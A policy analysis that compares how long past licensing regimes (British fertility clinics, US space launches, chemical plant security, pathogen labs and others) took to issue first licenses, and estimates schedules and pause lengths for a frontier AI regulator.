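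The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (Commencement No. 3) Order 1991* (1991) tied this provisional license to a named supervisor and the premises in the application, and let the HFEA add conditions. Embryo research projects qualified only if the voluntary body had already licensed them. In its letter, the HFEA also told clinics and researchers not to start any new licensable activity until they had a real license.

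The HFEA's chairman told clinics what a license would cost only on July 8, 1991, after long negotiations with the Treasury and the health department over the budget (Campbell, 1991, *Chair's letter*). Licensing began four weeks before the regulations on license committees and appeals took effect on August 29, so the first full license probably came at least ten months after the Act.

By July 1992, the HFEA had refused four of 157 applicants, two clinics and two research projects, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992). It licensed some others on the condition that they fix less serious faults. One clinic had to close because it was using fresh sperm without testing the donors for HIV. That clinic had presumably been treating patients on a provisional license until the HFEA assessed it, which was a drawback of the fast start.

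The voluntary body only partly explains the speed. According to a later answer in Hansard, 85 clinics that offered donor insemination applied during the provisional year, and nobody had licensed that treatment before August 1991. The provisional licenses covered these clinics too, so the HFEA could open on time without inspecting them first.

### American space launches

In 1982 the company Space Services had to deal with 18 government agencies and 22 federal statutes to launch a small test rocket, the Conestoga, from an island off Texas, according to the FAA. President Reagan put the Department of Transportation in charge of licensing in February 1984, and the department set up an office to do this. The office had existed for months when Congress passed the Commercial Space Launch Act that October.

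The first licensed launch still did not happen until March 1989, mainly because few companies wanted a license. FAA's *Origins of the Commercial Space Industry* explains that American rocket makers found it hard to compete with the space shuttle's government-subsidized launches. The government had also decided to phase out nearly all disposable rockets.

Demand for private launches appeared only after the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986. That August, Reagan stopped NASA from launching commercial satellites on the shuttle unless they needed its special abilities or foreign policy justified it. In February 1988 he ordered government agencies to buy launches from private companies. Space Services made the first licensed launch a year later, with a suborbital rocket, and McDonnell Douglas made the first licensed launch to orbit in August 1989.

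Counted from the August 1986 decision, the first license took 31 months instead of 53. Even 31 months overstates how long the regulator needed, because companies also needed time to find customers and prepare rockets. The department had interim licensing rules by February 1986 and final ones by April 1988, so it wrote much of the rules while it had few applications to process.

Demand for commercial space licenses stayed low for decades. Licensed or permitted operations took 32 years to reach 500 and then only four more to reach 1,000, according to FAA's *1,000 Commercial Space Operations* (2025). By contrast, frontier AI developers already have models to sell and would probably apply as soon as the law required a license.

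### Chemical plant security

In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) six months to write security rules for chemical plants that terrorists might attack or steal from. DHS published an interim final rule in April 2007. More than five years later, two DHS officials told Congress that the department had approved security plans for two plants (Spaulding and Wulf, 2012, *Statement for the Record*).

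Part of the delay came from the number of plants. DHS first had to list the chemicals that brought a plant under the rule, and it published the list, with 322 chemicals, in November 2007. It then received more than 41,000 initial forms and provisionally classed over 8,000 plants as high-risk. It began telling plants their final risk level in May 2009, and plants had to write a security plan only after they were told.

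The larger problem was that DHS's reviewers didn't know how to judge the plans. The rule set 18 broad performance standards, in areas such as controlling access and protecting computers, and let each plant decide how to meet them. According to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), DHS had not given its reviewers guidance on judging a plan as a whole, so they treated the standards as a list of specific requirements. An internal memo in November 2011, five years after the law, reported that DHS had not approved a single plan, couldn't hire people with the right skills for the program, and had yet to develop a process for compliance inspections.

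DHS's first attempt to fix the reviews created a new bottleneck. Specialists read different parts of each plan one after another, and then a single person checked the quality of every plan. Officials called this unsustainable. In July 2012 they switched to teams whose members read a plan at the same time, and began returning faulty plans as soon as they found a problem. They also approved plans conditionally, because DHS still hadn't decided how plants should check their staff for terrorist ties. By the end of 2012 they had approved 18 plans.

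About 3,120 plans were then awaiting approval. DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so clearing them would take 78 to 104 months. GAO therefore estimated seven to nine more years, not counting about 900 plants that had no final risk level yet. DHS thought a single plan would take six months if all went well and up to 20 months if it had to go back to the plant.

GAO's forecast turned out too pessimistic. DHS approved plans much faster once its reviewers had a workable method. It had approved 506 by early 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014), and 1,727 by July 2015, an average of about 55 a month from the end of 2012. GAO then expected DHS to finish the remaining 900 or so within a year, and Anderson (2019), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, confirmed that the backlog was gone.

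Checking whether plants followed their plans took longer still. According to GAO's 2015 report, DHS had inspected only 83 of the 1,727 plants with approved plans for compliance, and nearly half of those 83 were not fully compliant. GAO also estimated that more than 2,700 plants had misreported the distance within which a toxic release could cause serious injury. DHS had used these distances to assess risk without verifying them. By the end of fiscal 2018, the program had received about $911 million.

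The program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but a motion to take up the bill was blocked in the Senate (Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023)). In September 2026, GAO's *Chemical Security* recommended that DHS offer plants voluntary ways to check their staff for terrorist ties.

### Why some systems took so much longer

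#### Earlier schemes

The two fastest systems each built on an earlier scheme. Since 1997, the United States had required laboratories to register with the government if they shipped or received certain dangerous pathogens. When a 2002 law extended the requirement to laboratories that merely possessed the pathogens, officials already knew many of the laboratories it covered.

Voluntary testing of frontier AI in the United States and Britain gives evaluators experience with developers and their models. But the British fertility scheme also decided whether each clinic met its standards, while neither government's AI testers approve or refuse models. The testers could practice making such decisions by writing a trial decision, with reasons, for each model they test.

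#### Provisional licenses

Provisional licenses let a licensing law take effect before the agency has decided every application. Without them, the agency would have to delay the law or stop waiting applicants from operating. As the November 2003 deadline for pathogen laboratories approached, the government allowed provisional certificates for those that had applied but were still waiting for the FBI to finish background checks on their staff.

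Provisional permission with no end date can delay licensing decisions, as it did with tobacco. The 2009 law let products that had recently reached the market stay on sale if the manufacturer had filed a report by March 22, 2011. Manufacturers filed thousands of reports, but the FDA decided none until June 2013, when it authorized two cigarettes and rejected four other products. Companies with products already on sale had little reason to press for an answer. Chemical plants also kept operating while DHS worked out how to review them. British clinics' provisional licenses lasted at most a year, so the HFEA had to finish its inspections.

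An AI law could copy the British arrangement by treating models already on the market as provisionally licensed and requiring a full license for any more capable model. For new models, this would work much like a pause that ended for each developer when it received a license.

A one-year limit might also lead officials to approve a weak application, because a widely used model would have to go offline if they missed the deadline. A provisional license gives the government little control over a model whose weights anyone can download.

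#### Applicants who aren't ready

In several cases, the regulator had to wait for the industry. A nuclear company had to design and build a reactor before it could get an operating license. The AEC issued its first construction permits for large private power reactors in May 1956, 20 months after the law. One of them went to the Dresden plant in Illinois, which received its operating license in September 1959. British spaceports needed sites and customers as well as a license, though the government also took more than three years to finish the rules.

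AI developers can have a model ready before the licensing office opens, but they may not have the evidence they need for a license. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main burden of approval regulation is the testing that comes before the decision. If a regulator wanted results from an uplift trial, a developer that waited for the rule before starting one would delay its own license.

#### Standards that reviewers can't apply

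DHS's reviewers could not apply 18 broad standards consistently. Tobacco companies and the FDA had to work out what evidence would show that a new cigarette was "substantially equivalent" to an older one, and many of the companies' reports lacked information the FDA needed. By contrast, the British voluntary body had spent six years judging clinics before the HFEA took over.

More specific requirements are quicker to check but limit what companies can do. From June 2015, DHS offered lower-risk plants a faster route to approval if they adopted a list of specific security measures. Standard security plans were more flexible but took longer to process, according to GAO (2017). Few plants chose the faster route, so an AI regulator could not assume that developers would give up flexibility to save time.

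Of the four causes, unclear standards are the most worrying for AI. Reviewers told to refuse models with unacceptable catastrophic risk would be in much the same position as DHS's reviewers in 2007. Giving them worked examples of acceptable and unacceptable applications before the first real one arrived would help.

### What the dates leave out

Seven cases are too few for precise statistics, and they differ in country, decade and industry. The sample also leaves out systems that never issued a license. In December 2007, for example, Congress told DHS to register buyers and sellers of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that terrorists have used in bombs. When Spaulding and Wulf testified almost five years later, the program was still only a proposal, and DHS does not appear to have put it into effect since. Adding this unfinished case raises the median from 48 months to about 51 and leaves the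 range without an upper limit.

The date of a first license is also weak evidence of whether the regulator was competent. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers told it they lacked the information to be sure that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could operate without danger to the public. The AEC issued a construction permit that August anyway and left the open questions to be settled before it granted an operating license. A labor union sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. In October 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted, but no one was injured.

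Conditional permission worked tolerably in that case because years passed between the permit and the reactor's operation, and the AEC could still refuse the second license. An AI developer could finish training and release a model within months, so a regulator that approved the training run and left the hard questions for later would have much less time to settle them.

### A range for frontier AI

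If Congress passed a licensing law and left the agency to build everything afterward, the historical median of four years would be a reasonable first guess for the time to the first license. An AI office that issued its first license within two years would be faster than five of the seven earlier systems.

Several things about frontier AI justify a shorter estimate. The applicants already exist, and they are few. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may be feasible only when an industry has a limited number of firms, and in 2024 the Commerce Department expected its reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies. DHS approved 18 chemical facility security plans in the second half of 2012 despite its long queue, so a similar queue for frontier AI is unlikely. Some developers would release several models a year, but one review of a company's security could support more than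 one application.

Review speed matters more for AI license applications than it did for chemical plants, because a frontier model would probably be out of date after a 20-month review, while a plant would still be there. Even DHS's best case of six months would be a long wait for a developer. A licensing office therefore could not learn by sending plans back and forth, as the chemical program did, unless a pause had already stopped developers from releasing stronger models.

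An AI regulator could plausibly issue its first provisional licenses nine to 17 months after the law passes, if those licenses expire after a year and the regulator starts with an experienced testing body and a draft rule. That range comes from the licensing of British clinics and American pathogen laboratories. The British regulator had until month 21 to decide applications from existing clinics, which is probably the best historical guide to how soon full AI licenses could follow. But the first AI inspectors would lack experienced colleagues like those of the British inspectors, who already knew what a good clinic looked like.

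## The full schedule, with and without a pause

If Congress passed a bill that was already drafted in response to a crisis, a regulator could decide its first license application nine to 12 months later. Building the system would ordinarily take 27 to 34 months after the law passed, or more than four years if a late budget and a lawsuit delayed it. A 12-month pause that began when the law passed would be long enough only in the crisis case.

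### The combined estimates

The table gives the time for each task in months from when work on it can begin. For the two rows on checking developers' reports, the months run from the signing of the law. Where the evidence supported only one range, the typical figure is its midpoint.

| Task | Fast | Typical | Slow | Must follow | Can start before a pause? | Do votes or money shorten it? | Do new models make it out of date? |
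|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | ½ | 2–6 for drafting, then a wait for votes | No limit | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Thresholds only |
| Money | Up to 1 | 7–8 | 12–13 | Law | Yes, through a separate spending act | Yes | No |
| Licensing rule | 2–3 | 17–23 | 29 | Law | Drafting only | Yes, if Congress waives comments | Thresholds only |
| Reports from developers | 3 | 12 | 20–23 | Law | Yes | Yes | Thresholds only |
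| Document checks on reports | 6 | 9 | 12 | Reports | Yes | Yes | No |
| Audits of compute logs | 18 | 27 | 36 | Common log format | Yes | Partly | Slowly |
| Management requirements | 3 | 6 | 41 | Nothing | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
| Guideline for one type of test | 9 | 12 | Over 28 | A test method that works | Yes | A little | Yes |
| Test procedure | 3–6 | 8–12 | 24 | Access to models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
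| Inspectors for limited checks | 5–7 | 9–10 | 16–17 | Money; the rule, for practice | Yes, if developers let trainees in | Partly | Slowly |
| Inspectors for the whole job | 18 | 21 | 24 | Money; the rule, for practice | Yes, if developers let trainees in | A little | Partly |
| First application | 2–3 | 6 | 20 | Rule, tests and inspectors | As a trial run | Partly | Yes |

The fast figure for the first application assumes that five weeks of tests and a seven-week inspection happen at the same time, which leaves a few weeks for the decision. The other two figures are the times the Department of Homeland Security expected to need for a chemical plant's security plan.

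The table leaves out hiring, which takes the US government a little over three months on average. Hiring can be much faster in an emergency. The On-Site Inspection Agency assembled its first 42 staff in under four weeks in 1988, so the emergency case below allows one month for borrowing people from other agencies.

### The critical path in three cases

Each total below is in months from the signing of the law.

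| Build | Longest chain | First license |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Money (1) + borrowing staff (1) + training inspectors (5–7) + first application (2–3) | 9–12 |
| Normal | Rule (17–23) + inspectors' practice and examination (4–5) + first application (6) | 27–34 |
| Contested | Late budget and hiring (16–17) + rule (17–23) + court stay (12–36) + first application (6) | 51–82 |

#### The emergency build

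In the emergency build, the law includes start-up money and waives the comment period for the first rule. Other agencies lend experienced inspectors, an existing testing institute evaluates the models, and the license is provisional and expires after a year at most.

Training the inspectors takes longest. The test procedure is ready by month six at the latest, and the interim rule by month three. But the rule is ready at most about two months before the inspectors need it, because they finish their courses in month three or four and then use the rule for practice. If Congress didn't waive the comment period, the rule would take nine to 12 months and the first license would be delayed to between month 15 and month 20.

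#### The normal build

In the normal build, Congress gives the work to an existing office, whose staff start writing the rule at once. The yearly budget passes on time. New inspectors arrive between months 10 and 12 and finish their courses by month 14, but the rule isn't ready until month 17 at the earliest.

A bigger or earlier budget alone would therefore not bring the first license forward, but a finished draft of the rule would cut the total time to between 21 and 25 months. The wait for inspectors would then become the constraint, and including the funding in the licensing law as well would save about two more months.

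#### The contested build

The contested build starts with a new office that has no staff. The president signs the law in March, the next budget is five months late, and the first recruits arrive more than 16 months after the signing. Nobody can start writing the rule until then. Developers sue when it is finished, and a court suspends it until the case ends. The inspectors can train with willing developers in the meantime, so their training adds no time to the schedule.

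An existing office could have started on the rule immediately, which would cut the range to 35 to 65 months. Even so, the lawsuit could take longer than everything else combined. Congress could shorten it by sending challenges straight to an appeals court.

#### Before the law

These totals start when the president signs the law, but lead time starts earlier, with the decision to build. The time before signing adds about two weeks in the emergency case. In the other two cases, it adds two to six months of drafting, plus a wait for votes whose length nobody can estimate. In September 2026, no AI safety bill appeared to have enough support to pass, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

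### Comparison with earlier licensing systems

The emergency total is close to the shortest time taken by any of the seven earlier systems. British fertility licensing was the fastest, at nine months, followed by the system for American pathogen laboratories, at 17 months.

The time allowed for the interim rule is probably the most optimistic part of the emergency estimate. American officials took six months to write each of the two rules that Congress required under similar instructions, one for pathogens and one for chemical plants. If the AI rule also took six months, the first license would come in month 12 to 14, and a 12-month pause might be slightly too short.

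The normal total is shorter than five of the seven historical cases and well below their median of 48 months. It allows only 10 or 11 months between the rule and the first license. The fastest of the five comparable systems took 11 months for this step, and the median was 19. At that median pace, the first AI license would come in month 36 to 42. The small number of applicants justifies some optimism, but 27 months would be a good result.

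The low end of the contested range, 51 months, is about the historical median. The high end exceeds even the 71 months of the chemical plant program. Reaching the high end would take bad luck at every step, though it allows only six months for the first application. If reviewers repeatedly sent that application back, the schedule could grow by another 14 months.

### Pauses of 6, 12 and 24 months

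Suppose developers stop training and releasing stronger models on the day the president signs the law, and the government follows the emergency plan. The next table shows which tasks finish before the pause ends.

| Task | Ready in month | 6-month pause | 12-month pause | 24-month pause | Could be ready before the pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money, interim rule and first reports | 1–3 | In time | In time | In time | Only with earlier laws; officials can draft the rule |
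| Management requirements | 3–6 | In time | In time | In time | Yes |
| Test procedure | 3–6 | In time | In time | In time | Yes |
| Document checks on reports | 6–12 | Up to 6 months late | In time | In time | Yes, if reporting starts early |
| Inspectors for limited checks | 7–9 | 1–3 months late | In time | In time | Yes, with developers' consent |
| First provisional license | 9–12 | 3–6 months late | In time | In time | No |
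| First pass marks for dangerous capabilities | 15–18 | 9–12 months late | 3–6 months late | In time | Unlikely |
| Audits of compute logs | 18–36 | 12–30 months late | 6–24 months late | Up to 12 months late | Mostly |
| Inspectors for the whole job | 20–26 | 14–20 months late | 8–14 months late | Up to 2 months late | Mostly |

The estimate for setting pass marks includes a year of research after the test procedure is ready. Nobody has yet connected test scores to harm, and the estimate assumes that a year is enough to do so.

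At the end of the 12-month pause, the regulator can issue a license, but it has no settled pass marks and nobody fully trained to judge a safety case. Its first decisions would have to rest on provisional criteria.

The pause could be five or six months shorter and achieve the same result if the government prepared for it. If trained inspectors and a working test procedure were ready on the day of signing, only the interim rule (2–3 months) and the first application (2–3 months) would remain. The first license would then come after four to six months instead of nine to 12.

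Without the emergency plan, even a long pause might not be enough. In the normal build, a six-month pause would end with little more than the management requirements in place. After 12 months, the office would also have its funding, developers' reports, a test procedure and its first new inspectors, still in training. A 24-month pause would be long enough to finish the rule but would end three to 10 months before the first license. In the contested build, a 24-month pause would end at least nine months before the agency finished the rule.

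The law would have to specify what happens if the pause ends before the regulator can decide applications. If the license requirement takes effect anyway, developers can't release new models, and the pause continues without a vote. If the requirement is suspended, developers go back to releasing models without review. Congress could set a fixed end date and let officials extend it by 90 days at a time, with a new written finding for each extension, as the FRONTIER Act does for its emergency orders.

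### What enforcing a pause requires

A pause is meant to give the government time to build reporting and inspection systems, but the government also needs them to enforce a pause. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats the ability to restrain AI development as something society must build, alongside the ability to make AI safe and to assess its risks. On this view, a law ordering a halt provides only part of the ability to restrain development.

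Under the emergency plan, officials would receive the first reports in month three and could send inspectors in months seven to nine. A six-month pause would therefore end before inspections began, and a 12-month pause would be more than half over. Full audits of compute logs would take at least 18 months.

If the government instead waited to start the pause until it had inspectors to check compliance, it would be only two or three months from issuing the first provisional license. The administrative work would then hardly require a pause. The main reason to continue one would be to allow time for slower tasks, such as setting pass marks and giving inspectors experience with safety cases.

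The seriousness of this problem depends on what the pause forbids. Officials can spot a public release without inspectors. Training and internal use are much easier to hide, because the same chips can serve customers one week and train a new model the next. A halt to releases could therefore start almost at once, but a halt to training would depend mainly on developers' honesty until the checks were working.

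A government could reduce this dependence by building the shared parts first. In ControlAI's proposal, data centers and cloud companies would have to track their hardware and verify their customers to get a compute license. Officials could use those records to look for forbidden training during a pause. The reporting duty would be useful even if Congress never ordered a pause.

Evaluators who already work inside a company could help fill the gap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily. A few such evaluators would be more likely to notice a forbidden training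 run than officials reading quarterly reports, but their access would depend on the company's permission unless a law protected it. Future inspectors could also train alongside them before a licensing law exists.

International checks raise the same problem on a larger scale. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" won't solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An American pause would give the United States time to build an inspectorate, but its inspectors would have no right to enter a Chinese data center.

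### The same months now cover more progress

The faster AI models improve, the more a regulator's lead time matters. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to review internal data and interview about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR based its main estimate, 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), on an index of benchmark scores.

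The estimate depends heavily on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well it applies to messier work. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

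At twice the earlier rate, 24 months bring as much progress as 48 months used to. At 1.4 times the earlier rate, they bring as much as about 34 months used to. The table converts the lengths of the three builds in the same way, assuming the pace stays constant.

| Build | Calendar months | Months of progress at the earlier rate, if now 1.4 times as fast | If now twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 9–12 | 13–17 | 18–24 |
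| Normal | 27–34 | 38–48 | 54–68 |
| Contested | 51–82 | 71–115 | 102–164 |

A regulator would have to be built in half the time to face no more change along the way than it would have faced two years earlier. AI could speed up some of the staff's paperwork, but not the comment periods or the trainees' supervised practice. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. A developer can therefore benefit from better models throughout its research, while much of a regulator's timetable would stay the same.

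The faster pace harms testing most. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

#### If the short forecasts are right

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

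If the president signed a licensing law on March 1, 2027, the first license would come between December 2027 and March 2028 under the emergency build, and between June 2029 and January 2030 under the normal build. If the forecast is right, even the emergency regulator would probably make its first decision after AI had taken over most AI research, and its inspectors would have trained on companies where people still did much of that work.

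Forecasts this short deserve some caution. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. If the model could be that wrong about November, it could also be wrong about 2027, and progress could be faster than it forecasts as well as slower. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most people, including AI experts, had expected too little.

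The schedule is a problem even if the forecast is several years too early. If AI that could replace researchers arrived in 2030, it would still come before the first license under the contested build, and perhaps only months after the first license under the normal build.

### Arguments for and against pausing to build a regulator

The idea of using a pause this way became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked them to work with policymakers in the meantime to speed up the development of new regulatory authorities, oversight of large computing resources, and a system of audits and certification.

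Six months would have been long enough to start collecting reports and perhaps to begin testing. It would have been too short for a license, even with this report's emergency plan, which no government had prepared. Amodei now argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say how to use the time. Models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks today's models are far more useful for this research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is more about safety research than regulation, but it also applies to evaluators, who need capable models to develop good tests.

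#### Preparing without a halt

Developers did not pause in 2023, and Britain still began testing unreleased models within eight months. The EU wrote its code of practice while companies kept releasing models, and California started collecting incident reports. These cases suggest that officials could draft the rule, train inspectors and build secure facilities in 2027 without stopping anyone's research.

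The July 2026 letter from AI company employees, which the AI Futures Project quotes, likewise asked for "technical and governance tools" rather than an immediate halt. Supporters of a pause can agree to building these tools, since they would make a later pause shorter and easier to check.

The case for preparing without a pause is weaker where the work depends on the models themselves, as setting pass marks does. More money would help a testing institute hire people, but it wouldn't keep the models unchanged for long enough to compare their test scores with months of real use.

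#### Losing the sense of urgency

A halt could also slow the regulator down. Developers would press hard for decisions, unlike the tobacco companies and chemical plants that could keep operating while they waited. The greater danger is that Congress would lose interest once the immediate threat seemed over, and then delay the budget or reopen the law.

A fixed end date can help maintain pressure to finish. The experts who wrote the EU's code finished three weeks before the duties it covered began. But the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI when the standards were late, and officials who expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

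Emergencies can produce institutions quickly, but an AI regulator created in response to an emergency might come too late to prevent it. Mark and Scher point out that Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine program, began two months after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

#### China and the companies that would benefit

The main political objection is that a pause would help China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States couldn't have a moratorium because it would lose its edge, and that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to. Amodei gives a similar reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and also citing the benefits of AI. He still wants a slower pace and a law that lets the government block dangerous models.

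The AI Futures Project replies that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. China would still gain some ground during a pause, since its developers also do their own research. It would gain more in a longer pause, which is another reason to finish as much of the licensing and inspection system as possible beforehand.

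Some critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). A pause would protect a developer from competitors about to release better models if its own best model was already on sale. Licensing could prolong that advantage if the office took six months to review each application. But the industry isn't united behind a slowdown, since the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

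#### A year for an international framework

On November 23, Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

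One year matches the emergency schedule for a single government with a ready draft, but it is very short for many governments that have to agree. Formal international standards usually take about three years, and the inspectors who enforce the ban on chemical weapons had four years to prepare before the treaty took effect. By November 2027, countries could plausibly agree on incident reporting and a list of risks to test for. A common testing regime with its own inspectors would probably take longer.

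#### A pause now or a waiting period

Supporters of an immediate pause don't think there is time to prepare one properly. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has warned that AI could take over within six to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right about the danger, waiting seven to nine months for inspectors would be reckless, and a pause with weak checks would be better than none. The end of the pause would then depend on progress in safety research, which is much harder to predict than a regulator's schedule.

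Amodei's alternative is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland thinks that, if it stayed in place, it would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

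These estimates are highly uncertain. Two months would be about enough time to decide one application in the emergency build, and would cover less than half of the inspectors' training.
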